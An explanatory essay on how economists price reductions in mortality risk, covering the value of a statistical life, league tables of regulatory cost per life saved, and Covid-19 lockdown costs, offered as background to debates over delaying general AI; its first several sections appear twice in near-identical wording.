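# What societies have paid to reduce catastrophe risk, and what it implies for delaying AI

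## How a reduction in the risk of death is priced

Governments have more than once accepted lower output to reduce a large danger. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they shut businesses and kept people at home. Regulators made nuclear plants more expensive to build so that accidents would be rarer, and some countries closed working reactors. Climate policy raises the cost of energy now to limit warming later. An economist can describe each of these as trading some amount of income for some reduction in the risk of death. The same kind of trade comes up in arguments over whether to delay general AI (AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people do), because a delay would also give up growth for safety.

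Comparing exchanges this different requires a common unit. Economists use the value of a statistical life, a term that misleads most people when they first see it.

### The value of a statistical life

The starting point is willingness to pay, the most that people would give up for a stated reduction in risk. Suppose that each of 10,000 people faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and that each would pay $1,000 to be rid of it. If the hazard stays, one of them will die on average. If it goes, none will. Together they would pay $10 million, and that total is the value of a statistical life: what a group would together pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death averted. For a single person the same figure is a ratio:

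value of a statistical life = willingness to pay / fall in the probability of death = $1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose it will be. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, an explanatory page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, states that the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The agency once proposed dropping the term "value of a statistical life" and quoting prices per "micro-risk", a one in a million chance of dying. A value of $10 million per statistical life is equivalent to $10 per person per micro-risk, but the second figure sounds less like the price of someone's life.

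*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) describes the value of reducing the risk of death as people's willingness to exchange their own income for the risk reductions they themselves experience. Richer people have more income to exchange, so the value rises with income, which affects every comparison between countries or decades. A low figure in a poor country reflects what people there can afford.

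The risks involved are also small. The EPA says its rules typically reduce each person's risk of death by no more than about 1 in 1,000 a year. It is disputed whether the same price applies to much larger risks.

### Where the figure comes from

A 1 in 10,000 reduction in the risk of death has no market price, so economists have to infer one. Much of the evidence comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one pays $400 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 25,000 annual chance of a fatal accident, workers who choose the riskier job accept $10 million per expected death. Real jobs also differ in other ways, so researchers collect wages and fatality rates across many occupations and fit a regression that holds education, experience, industry and other factors constant. They estimate the price from the remaining relationship between pay and fatality risk.

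That step can go wrong in several ways. People in dangerous jobs may differ from other workers in ways the data do not record, such as bargaining power or taste for risk, and many may not know the risks they face. An analyst can also try many versions of the regression and stop at one that gives a plausible number. Purchases of safer cars, bicycle helmets and smoke detectors offer a check from outside the labour market, but estimates based on them have similar problems.

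The other method is to describe a small reduction in risk to a sample of people and record what they say they would pay for it. Surveys reach the old, the sick and children's parents, whom wage data miss, but respondents don't actually pay, and people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. US practice has favoured wage data. The EPA drew its standing figure from 26 studies, 21 based on wages and five on surveys, and The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* credits much of the federal consensus to the labour-market work of the economist W. Kip Viscusi and others.

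The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, did the widest pooling of both kinds of evidence in 2025. It assembled more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries and based its values on the roughly 2,400 that date from 2009 to 2023. Mean values were about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries. Income was perhaps the most important determinant.

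### What US agencies use now

Federal figures are higher than that. For 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The department started from a literature review with a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, took the midpoint of about $9 million as its central value, and has since raised all three numbers by about 55 per cent for inflation and growth in real incomes. Because the high estimate is more than three times the low one, any conclusion that holds at $14 million but fails at $7 million deserves little trust.

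The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $11.6 million for 2020 and $9.1 million for 2012. The $10 million that people still quote matches the department's values for 2016 and 2017. It is convenient for mental arithmetic but about 30 per cent below the current value. Some regulators, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have their own figures.

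The EPA's default value of a statistical life has long been $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, adjusted to the year of the analysis. Fortune (2026) gives about $11.7 million as the recent equivalent. But in a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency's stated reason was that the old cost-benefit comparisons conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul our air* (2026), an opinion article hostile to the change, lists later rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products in which the agency did the same.

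Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published confidence intervals and sensitivity tests for decades, and that its turbine analysis gave only six lines to the uncertainty in its costs. Their argument is the stronger one, and I think most economists would agree, because leaving a benefit out of the sum counts it as zero, and nobody claims that zero is the best estimate. The agency also produced no new evidence about what people will pay for safety, so its decision is no reason to revise the $14 million.

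## How a reduction in the risk of death is priced

Governments have accepted lower output to reduce large dangers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they shut businesses and kept people at home. Regulators made nuclear plants more expensive to build so that accidents would be rarer, and some countries closed working reactors. Climate policy raises the cost of energy now to limit warming later. Economists can describe each of these policies as giving up a certain amount of income for a certain reduction in the risk of death. The same trade-off arises in arguments over whether to delay general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, because a delay would also give up economic growth for safety.

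Comparing such different exchanges requires a common unit. Economists use the "value of a statistical life", a term that most people misunderstand at first.

### The value of a statistical life

The starting point is willingness to pay, the most that people would give up for a stated reduction in risk. Suppose that each of 10,000 people faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and that each would pay $1,000 to be rid of it. If the hazard stays, one of them will die on average. If it goes, none will. Together they would pay $10 million, and that total is the value of a statistical life: what a group would together pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death averted. For a single person the same figure is a ratio:

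value of a statistical life = willingness to pay / fall in the probability of death = $1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million

The life is called "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose it will be. The US Environmental Protection Agency warns on its explanatory page, *Mortality Risk Valuation*, that the value of a statistical life does not show what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The agency once proposed dropping the term and quoting prices per "micro-risk", a one in a million chance of dying. A value of $10 million per statistical life is equivalent to $10 per person for each micro-risk, though the smaller figure sounds less like the price of someone's life.

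*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) describes the value of a reduction in the risk of death as people's willingness to exchange their own income for the risk reductions they experience. Richer people have more income to exchange, so the value rises with income, which affects every comparison between countries or decades. A low figure in a poor country largely reflects what people there can afford.

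The EPA says its rules typically reduce each person's risk of death by no more than about 1 in 1,000 a year. Economists dispute whether the same price applies to much larger risks.

### Where the figure comes from

Reductions in the risk of death are not sold directly, so economists have to infer their price. Much of the evidence comes from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal accident each year and pays $400 more. Workers who choose the riskier job accept $400 for a risk of 0.00004, which again works out to $10 million per expected death. Because real jobs also differ in other ways, researchers collect wages and fatality rates across many occupations and fit a regression that controls for education, experience, industry and other factors. They estimate the price from the relationship that remains between pay and danger.

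That step can go wrong in several ways. People in dangerous jobs may differ from other workers in ways that the data do not record, such as bargaining power or taste for risk, and many may not know how dangerous their jobs are. An analyst can also try many versions of the regression and stop at one that happens to give a plausible number. Analysts can check the results against what people pay for safer cars, bicycle helmets and smoke detectors, but those estimates have similar problems.

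The other method is to ask a sample of people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. Surveys can include people whom wage data miss, such as the retired, but respondents don't actually pay, and tiny probabilities are hard to think about. US practice has leaned towards wage data. The EPA drew its standing figure from 26 studies, 21 using wages and five using surveys. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* traces much of the federal consensus to the labour-market work of the economist W. Kip Viscusi and others.

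In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, assembled the widest pool of both kinds of evidence, with more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. It based its values on the roughly 2,400 estimates that date from 2009 to 2023. Mean values were about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and between $7.1 million and $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries.

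### What US agencies use now

Federal figures are higher than that. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' central value for 2026 as $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. The department started from a literature review with a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars and took the midpoint, about $9 million, as its central value. It has since raised all three numbers by about 55 per cent for inflation and growth in real incomes. The high estimate is more than three times the low one, so a conclusion that holds at $14 million but not at $7 million deserves little trust.

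The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with values current to March 2026) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $11.6 million for 2020 and $9.1 million for 2012. The round $10 million that people still quote matches the department's values for 2016 and 2017. It is handy for mental arithmetic but nearly 30 per cent below the 2025 value. Some regulators, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have their own figures.

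The EPA's default value of a statistical life has long been $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, adjusted to the year of the analysis. Fortune (2026) puts the more recent equivalent at about $11.7 million. But in January 2026, in a rule on gas turbines, the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency said the old comparisons conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul our air* (2026), a Mother Jones opinion article opposed to the change, lists later rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products in which the agency did the same.

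Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency had published confidence bounds and sensitivity tests for decades, and that its turbine analysis gave only six lines to the uncertainty in costs. Treating costs and benefits so differently is hard to defend, because leaving a benefit out of the sum counts it as zero, which is nobody's best estimate. In any case, the agency offered no new evidence about what people will pay for safety, so its decision is no reason to revise the $14 million figure.

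### Life-years

A single value per life treats the deaths of a 20-year-old and an 85-year-old as equal losses. When the people saved differ widely in age, analysts sometimes count life-years (years of remaining life) instead of lives.

The HHS method starts from a person aged 40, who can expect 40.7 more years. Analysts discount those years, counting a later year as worth less than an earlier one. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the 40.7 years shrink to 23.1, and $14.1 million divided by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per life-year. At 7 per cent, they shrink to 13.7, and Kearsley arrives at $1,030,000. With no discounting, the result would be about $346,000, roughly a third of the figure at 7 per cent.

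At $611,000 per year of life, preventing the death of someone with ten years left is worth about $5.2 million, and preventing the death of someone with sixty years left is worth about $17 million. A policy that mostly protects old people therefore looks much less attractive when its benefits are measured in life-years rather than lives saved.

Whether to adjust the value for age is partly a moral question, and agencies' attempts to do so have drawn objections. The EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in a 2003 analysis and met an outcry. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value for minors at twice the adult figure, or $26 million, as a sensitivity test. It withdrew that guidance in February 2026, objecting in its Federal Register notice (2026) that the doubling rested on four surveys and would halve a person's value on their eighteenth birthday. The OECD recommends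 no adjustment for age. Viscusi also rejects arbitrary discounts for older people but accepts using life-years to value small changes in life expectancy.

### From a policy to a price

The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce the risk of death. The implied cost per life is the total cost of a measure divided by the number of deaths it averted, or was expected to avert. ACUS's *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988) pointed out that anyone can calculate the implied cost per life even for an agency that refuses to put a price on life.

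For a measure that costs a whole economy some of its output, the calculation takes one line:

implied cost per life = (share of GDP given up × GDP per head) / (fall in each person's probability of death)

The size of the population does not appear. It multiplies both the total cost and the number of deaths averted, and so cancels out.

An invented country has 50 million people and a GDP of $60,000 per head. An epidemic would kill 0.15 per cent of them this year. The government imposes restrictions that lower output by 2 per cent for the year and reduce the risk to 0.05 per cent. Each person gives up $1,200, and each person's probability of death falls by 0.001. The implied cost per life saved is $1,200 / 0.001, or $1.2 million. Dividing the $60 billion of lost output by the 50,000 deaths averted gives the same figure. This is far below a value of $14.1 million per life, so the restrictions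 were well worth their cost.

The formula also works in reverse, giving the largest loss that a given reduction in risk would justify. At $14.1 million per life, a fall of 0.001 in the risk of death is worth $14,100 to each person, so the country should have been willing to lose up to 23.5 per cent of a year's GDP for it. Some readers will take that as a case for far stricter measures, and others as a sign that the value per life is becoming an unreliable measure.

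The same formula applies to catastrophe risk, the probability of an event that kills or impoverishes a large share of a population at once. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the disaster would kill one person in ten. Each person's probability of death again falls by 0.001 (0.01 × 0.1), so at the same cost the price per life is still $1.2 million. In this case, though, by far the most likely outcome is that no disaster happens with or without the measure, and the government's $60 billion saves no lives.

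### Deaths averted, and the cost of the last one

In the epidemic example, the cost per death prevented is $60 billion divided by the 50,000 deaths that the restrictions prevented, not by the 25,000 that occurred despite them. Dividing by the 25,000 gives $2.4 million, which is meaningless, because by that method a measure that prevented every death would look infinitely expensive. Statisticians can count the deaths that occurred, but the number prevented always has to be estimated with a model of what would have happened without the restrictions. The $60 billion also depends on such an estimate, because output forgone is the gap between actual GDP and what GDP would have been without the restrictions, and an uncontrolled epidemic would have hurt the economy too.

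An average cost per life can also hide measures that fail the test. Suppose the restrictions had two parts. Testing and isolating the sick cost $15 billion and averted 47,500 deaths, about $316,000 each. Closing shops and schools cost the other $45 billion and averted the remaining 2,500, at $18 million each. The average is still $1.2 million, but the closures cost more per life than the $14.1 million threshold. A government deciding whether to go one step further needs the marginal cost, which is the cost per life of that step alone. Historical studies mostly yield averages, because the measures took effect together and their effects are hard to separate.

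### Levels and growth rates

The 2 per cent loss in the example lasted one year, after which output returned to its old path. If the same country instead had a lasting fall in its growth rate, from 2.0 to 1.9 per cent a year, the loss in the first year would be $60 a head, which hardly anyone would notice.

| Year | Shortfall in that year's GDP | Loss per head that year | Total loss per head so far |
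|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | $60 | $60 |
| 10 | 1.0% | $710 | $3,710 |
| 20 | 1.9% | $1,730 | $16,160 |
| 30 | 2.9% | $3,150 | $40,910 |

Doubling the period from 10 years to 20 more than quadruples the total loss, because each year adds a larger loss than the one before. Over 30 years, growth that is 0.1 percentage points lower costs each person about 34 times as much as the one-year loss of 2 per cent. Discounting at 3 per cent reduces the total to about $22,300, which is still nearly 19 times the one-year loss. If growth returns to 2.0 per cent in year 31, GDP stays 2.9 per cent below its old path unless faster growth later makes up the difference.

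A fall in the level of GDP can be just as costly if output never returns to its old path. Output that stays 2 per cent below that path for 30 years costs about $49,700 a head, more than the slower growth does over the same period. In studies, "a 2 per cent loss of GDP" may refer to the one-year dip or the permanent drop, and the permanent drop costs about 40 times as much.

If each of these losses bought a single reduction of 0.001 in the risk of death, the implied cost per life would be $1.2 million for the one-year dip, about $41 million for the slower growth and about $50 million for the permanent drop. But costs and risks have to cover the same period. If slower growth lowered each person's risk by 0.001 in every one of the 30 years, the reductions would add up to about 0.03, and the cost would fall to roughly $1.4 million per life.

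## When a policy shows what a society will pay for safety

If a government considers a measure for a month and then drops it, analysts can still work out its implied cost per life. That figure is no evidence of what a society will pay, because nobody gave up anything for the measure.

People use "the price of a life" for at least three different numbers. The official price is the figure in an agency's guidance, such as the $14.1 million that HHS uses for 2026. Analysts are supposed to apply it, but agencies sometimes adopt measures that cost far more per life saved and fail to adopt cheaper ones. The stated price is what people tell researchers they would pay. The implied price is the expected cost per life saved by a measure that officials approved.

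A revealed trade-off is an exchange of output for safety inferred from what a society did, so it has to come from an implied price. An implied price is good evidence only under certain conditions:

- The government carried out the measure.
- Somebody bore the cost. If firms ignored a rule, the expense in the forecast never arose.
- Those who decided knew roughly what the measure would cost. A bill that surprises everyone doesn't show that anyone would have agreed to it.
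- The policy caused the cost. In a pandemic people also stay at home out of private caution, and no policy is responsible for that part of the lost output.
- Reducing the risk in question was the purpose. If a rule prevents cancer and also protects rivers, dividing its whole cost by the cancer deaths overstates what people paid to avoid them.

Even a measure that meets all of these conditions gives only a bound on what a society will pay. Suppose a government installs crash barriers at $1 million per life saved. It might have been willing to pay $10 million, so we learn only that it would pay at least $1 million, and we can't conclude from the low cost that it places a low value on lives. If it then rejects barriers on a quieter road because they would cost $20 million per life saved, we also learn that its limit is below $20 million.

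### A league table of 587 measures

The best-known collection of implied prices is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Graham and colleagues, 1995). The researchers searched publicly available economic analyses for anything that reduced the probability of premature death in some group of Americans, from airbags and vaccinations to controls on benzene and doctors' advice to stop smoking. They took their estimates of costs and deaths from these analyses and, where they could, revised them to a common definition, net cost per year of life saved.

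The 587 interventions had a median cost of $42,000 per life-year. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for control of toxins such as arsenic, asbestos and radiation. Some interventions saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year. HHS's current value works out at about $611,000 per life-year with 3 per cent discounting. The median toxin control cost more than four times that, even before adjusting for three decades of inflation, while the median medical intervention cost far less.

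Tengs and Graham then estimated how many lives were lost because of this spread. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) describes how they did it. They kept the 185 interventions with national data and recorded, with the help of two independent experts, what percentage of the target population was receiving each one in 1992. Then they calculated the effect of moving money from the interventions that saved few life-years per dollar to those that saved many. They concluded that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year for the same spending, or save as many lives as it already did for $31.1 billion a year less. Graham told Congress that the existing pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder".

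That conclusion depends on the money actually being spent. Suppose an analyst counts $100 million a year as the cost of a rule that no firm obeys, then moves that sum to a vaccine that saves a life for every $100,000. The analyst would calculate 1,000 extra lives saved a year, but firms aren't spending the $100 million, so it isn't available to buy the vaccine.

### Rules that nobody paid for

Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that the Harvard results included a good deal of money that was never spent. She went back to the studies behind the table and found that the EPA had put into effect only 11 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. Thirty-one of the 90 were bans on asbestos products. The EPA never banned ten of those products, and a federal appeals court overturned its bans on the other 21 in 1991.

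Toxin controls made up nine of the ten most expensive of the 587 interventions, and no agency had implemented any of the nine. The most expensive, at $99 billion per life-year, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that the EPA had not even proposed. Graham nevertheless called it an "EPA standard" and wrote of the costs that it "imposes".

Agencies often rejected the controls in the table because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits. Many of the extreme figures are therefore prices the government refused to pay, so the table is not a reliable record of what Americans paid for safety.

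Tengs had a partial answer. She and her co-authors had said in 1995 that their list included measures implemented fully, partly or not at all. That is fine in a catalogue of options, as Heinzerling agreed. In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs (2002) restated the claim in modest terms, saying that moving resources to more cost-effective interventions would save more lives for the same money. She also denied, in written testimony to the Senate, that either paper analyzed the regulatory system.

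The dispute then turned to the implementation rates. Tengs said that the 1996 study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of its 185 interventions. Since 79 of the environmental measures had never come into force, she and Graham must have treated at least 59 of them as partly or fully in operation. She said they did so because experts had told them some firms might be taking such steps without a rule. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Heinzerling objected that Tengs still had not said which measures these were, what rates the experts gave or why they found them plausible. Graham had not answered Heinzerling's request for the rates either.

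Heinzerling's argument is stronger. A firm has little reason to spend millions of dollars per life-year on a benefit that goes mostly to other people. There is also direct evidence in one case, since a later report by Tengs listed the asbestos ban as 100 per cent implemented, years after the court had struck it down. How far the 60,200 should fall is less clear. Heinzerling points out that more than half of the potential gain was in medicine and only about 5 per cent in toxin control. But those are shares of the extra lives saved, and they don't show where the money would come from. If much of the money came from rules that didn't exist, much of the gain in medicine would disappear too. Nobody outside the project can work out the correction without the implementation rates.

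Heinzerling and Tengs also disagreed about what the table measured. Heinzerling objected that it left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which environmental rules are partly meant to prevent. Tengs replied that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits as well. That is true, but when a rule was also meant to achieve other things, dividing its full cost by the life-years it saved overstates what society paid for each one.

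Discounting raised the figures further. The Harvard calculations discounted future years of life by 5 per cent a year, so a year saved three decades from now counted less than a quarter as much as a year saved today. Cancer, often the only fatal disease for which analysts had numbers, usually develops long after exposure. Tengs cited professional guidelines that recommend discounting, but Heinzerling considered it a moral choice that no professional consensus could settle.

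### Mistakes in the entries

Some of the estimates were also inconsistent. Heinzerling found that some measures were listed more than once, with estimates by different analysts. Controlling arsenic at glass plants cost $2.3 million per life-year in one entry and $51 million in another. A ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation was listed at both $11,000 and $220,000. In the smaller set of 185, controls on radioactive emissions from elemental phosphorus plants appeared five times. Since two estimates for the same ban differed twentyfold, a gap of that size between different measures may not mean much.

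Puskin and Bunger (1996), who worked at the EPA, identified a different source of error in their *Comments on Tengs et al*. The Harvard group had taken some estimates from secondary literature and repeated its mistakes. This produced a "highly inflated" cost per life-year for controls on radioactive emissions from uranium fuel cycle facilities and from facilities that are licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or are outside the Department of Energy. Anyone who cites the 1995 table as evidence about nuclear safety should leave these entries out.

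### What agencies adopted and what they refused

An older list allows a cleaner test, because it records what happened to each rule. *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, usually known as Morrall's table, covers 44 federal regulations from 1967 to 1986 and marks each as final, proposed or rejected. The costs are in 1984 dollars and are per life rather than per life-year. These eight entries give an idea of the range:

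| Regulation | Agency and year | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering column protection | NHTSA, 1967 | 1,300 | $100,000 | Final |
| Passive restraints and belts | NHTSA, 1984 | 1,850 | $300,000 | Final |
| Acrylonitrile | OSHA, 1978 | 6.9 | $37.6 million | Final |
| Asbestos | OSHA, 1986 | 74.7 | $89.3 million | Final |
| DES in cattle feed | FDA, 1979 | 68 | $132 million | Final |
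| Arsenic from glass manufacturing | EPA, 1986 | 0.25 | $142 million | Rejected |
| Acrylonitrile, second entry | OSHA, 1978 | 0.6 | $308 million | Rejected |
| Formaldehyde | OSHA, 1985 | 0.01 | $72 billion | Proposed |

(NHTSA regulates road vehicles, OSHA regulates workplaces and the FDA regulates food and drugs. DES is a synthetic hormone.)

The most expensive of the 44 rules cost 720,000 times as much per life saved as the cheapest, but the 11 most expensive had all been rejected or were still only proposals. Among the 26 final rules, the highest cost is $132 million per life saved, about 1,300 times the lowest. Even that ratio may be too large, because the $132 million figure, which is for the cattle drug DES, is hard to believe. At 68 lives saved a year, it implies that doing without the drug cost about $9 billion annually.

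The cost per life saved still varies widely after these removals, so Heinzerling's objection doesn't fully explain the variation. Fourteen of the final rules cost less than $3 million per life saved, and 11 of those deal with crashes, fires and similar accidents. The ten that cost more than $19 million all limit exposure to toxic or radioactive substances. They would fail a test at today's figure of $14.1 million per life, even without adjusting their costs for inflation since 1984.

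The rejected rules can set upper limits on what agencies would pay to save a life. The two acrylonitrile entries have the same agency, year and initial risk, so the second looks like a stricter version of the first. If so, OSHA was willing to pay $37.6 million per life saved but not $308 million. The EPA's most expensive final rule, on waste from active uranium mills, cost $53 million per life saved, and its cheapest rejected rule would have cost $142 million. If the EPA rejected rules because of their cost, the most it would pay per life saved in the mid-1980s was between those two figures.

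The table sets no such upper limit for car safety, because every NHTSA rule in it was final and none cost more than $1.3 million per life. The agency may have valued lives as highly as the EPA did but had cheaper ways to save them. To show that a country is wasting chances to save lives, one has to find cheap measures it left undone while paying for expensive ones. Tengs and Graham were right to ask how many people each intervention reached, but there were problems with their answers.

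### Whether people want to pay more for some lives

The spread may also reflect what people want. They may consider a death from polluted air worse than a death from smoking, in which case a government that spends more to prevent it is following their wishes. *Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs* (Subramanian and Cropper, 2000) tested this in a telephone survey of 1,013 Americans in late 1993.

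The interviewer described a public health programme and an environmental one, both in a state other than the respondent's own. One pair was smoking education and control of industrial air pollution, and another was colon cancer screening and treatment of drinking water. The interviewer asked which programme would be better for society if both cost the same and saved the same number of lives. The interviewer then asked again, supposing that the programme the respondent had not chosen saved several times as many lives, with the multiple picked at random. Most respondents answered both questions for two of the six pairs.

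When both programmes saved the same number of lives, between 54 and 72 per cent of respondents chose the environmental one, depending on the pair. The preference was usually mild. By the study's estimates, the median respondent was indifferent between saving 100 lives by controlling industrial air pollution and saving 159 through smoking education. For drinking water, 100 lives were equivalent to 107 saved by cancer screening. The largest gap was between a ban on pesticides on fruit and radon control in homes, where 100 lives saved by the ban were equivalent to 213 saved by radon control. The median respondent leaned towards airbags over vehicle emission controls, which had to save 120 lives to match 100 saved by airbags.

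A sizeable minority preferred one programme even when the other saved far more lives. When smoking education saved 100 times as many lives as air pollution control, 21 per cent still chose pollution control. At the same ratio, 27 per cent chose drinking water treatment over cancer screening, and 30 per cent chose vehicle emission controls over airbags. In the other direction, about 13 per cent still chose smoking education when pollution control saved 50 times as many lives.

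More than half of those who chose an air pollution programme said they had other benefits in mind, such as cleaner air or less acid rain. Their choices therefore don't show that they were indifferent to deaths, nor do they reveal a price for lives alone. The exact ratios also deserve some caution. Respondents tended to switch when the other programme saved more lives, but the share who switched did not rise steadily with the number of lives, which is a common weakness in surveys about risk.

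The survey gives little support to the popular explanation that people pay more to remove risks others impose on them. Respondents did blame smokers more than people who breathe polluted air, but blame had almost no effect on which programme they chose. They cared much more about how serious the risk was. If respondents rated one programme's risk as twice as serious, the other programme had to save about two and a half times as many lives to be equally attractive.

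The fifth of respondents whom no number of lives would persuade to switch might account for the differences in cost if they had enough influence over policy, but the median respondent's preferences could not. Subramanian and Cropper cite an EPA estimate of about $650,000 per life for radon control, and costs that often run to tens of millions per life for removing pesticide residues. That is a ratio of at least 15 to one, but the median respondent would accept only a little over two to one. The comparison is rough because the published costs are averages and the theory calls for marginal costs, but the gap is large.

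The paper favours an institutional explanation. Legislators vote on public health programmes and fund them from taxes, so they see the cost when they decide. Agencies set environmental rules, and the cost reaches the public through product prices, wages and profits, where few people notice it. Nobody has the job of comparing the programmes with the rules. If this explanation is right, an expensive pollution rule shows what an agency was prepared to impose when most of the people paying did not notice the cost. It is much weaker evidence of what those people would have accepted if they had noticed.

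## Pandemic restrictions and the price of a life they implied

The output lost to the Covid-19 restrictions of spring 2020 and the deaths they averted both depend on what people would have done without any orders. The more people would have stayed at home anyway out of fear, the less output the orders cost and the fewer lives they saved. An estimate of the price per life saved therefore has to assume the same behavior when calculating both figures, but the best-known estimates use a different assumption for each.

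### Output lost in the first half of 2020

Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2020), in *Macroeconomic Outcomes and COVID-19*, added up the GDP each country lost in the first two quarters of 2020 and expressed it as a share of a full year's output. The United Kingdom, Spain and Italy each lost about 6 per cent, or roughly 22 days of production, while Taiwan's economy grew. The two economists then compared these losses with deaths from Covid-19 up to 9 October.

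| Country | GDP lost, as a share of a year's output | Covid-19 deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6% | over 600 |
| Sweden | 2% | 575 |
| Norway | 2% | 50 |
| Denmark | slightly over 2% | 115 |
| Germany | slightly over 2% | 115 |

Dividing the extra output that one country in such a table lost by the deaths it avoided relative to another does not give a meaningful price per life. Norway had 525 fewer deaths per million than Sweden at no extra cost, so its price would be zero. The United Kingdom lost three times as much output as Sweden and had at least as many deaths, so its extra loss would appear to have saved no lives.

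Fernández-Villaverde and Jones attribute the pattern to luck and health policy. Some places were unlucky because the virus reached them before hospitals knew how to treat it. Masks, better ventilation and protection for nursing homes can prevent deaths with little loss of production, and customers are more willing to go out when fewer people are dying. For a given health policy and amount of luck, a country still has to choose between output and deaths, but comparing it with other countries doesn't show how much output it would lose for each death prevented.

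Employment records give a slightly better comparison for Scandinavia. Juranek and colleagues estimated how many spells of unemployment and furlough Sweden avoided by having looser rules than its neighbours. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones use those figures to make a crude estimate that Norway lost about 61 jobs per life saved, relative to Sweden. Many of those jobs were only suspended, and the calculation does not control for other differences between the two countries.

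### How much of the loss came from orders

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the effects of government orders and private caution in the United States. They used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count customer visits to more than 2.25 million businesses between March and mid-May 2020.

They compared businesses in the same commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work) but under different rules. The Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island, for example, had a stay-at-home order, while the neighbouring Iowa towns of Davenport and Bettendorf did not. People on both sides faced much the same outbreak and heard much the same news, so a difference in visits to businesses probably came from the order.

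When Goolsbee and Syverson compared visits with and without an order in force, orders seemed to halve customer traffic. Adjusting for the number of Covid deaths in each county cut the estimate by about a quarter. Comparing only businesses in the same commuting zone in the same week reduced it to about 7 per cent. Total traffic had fallen by 60 percentage points, and the orders accounted for only 7 of them.

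Several checks support the result. The estimate was almost the same whether the comparison places never had an order or adopted one later. Customers did not rush to the shops in the week before an order, nor did they start travelling further to escape it. Visits fell by 8 per cent when orders began and rose by about 5 per cent when governments lifted them. Fear seems to explain most of the rest of the fall in visits. Traffic was collapsing before most orders took effect, it fell more in counties with more deaths, and customers avoided large, busy shops more than small, quiet ones in the same industry.

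The method is limited because phones record visits rather than spending, and the study leaves out industries such as manufacturing, where customers don't turn up in person. The comparison also removes any effect shared by both sides of a border. If the Illinois order convinced people in Iowa that the virus was dangerous, so they stayed at home, the study counts their decision as private caution.

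Gupta and colleagues attributed much more of the loss to governments, estimating that state policies caused 60 per cent of the 12-point fall in the US employment rate between January and April 2020. Goolsbee and Syverson object that the study could not rule out that job losses began before the policies did. *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a more recent US analysis, still cites the 60 per cent figure when discussing the cost of workplace closures. It measures that cost by the number of jobs lost and each state's median income.

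*Covid-19 restriction policies and shopping streets* reports that footfall dropped by 45 to 50 per cent around the start of both the first and the second lockdown. People had been keeping their distance for months by the second lockdown, so new caution is a less likely explanation for that drop. These drops are partly compatible with the small effect in the phone data, because an order that shuts clothes shops keeps people away from shopping streets but sends some of them to supermarkets. Goolsbee and Syverson found a large shift from "nonessential" businesses to "essential" ones.

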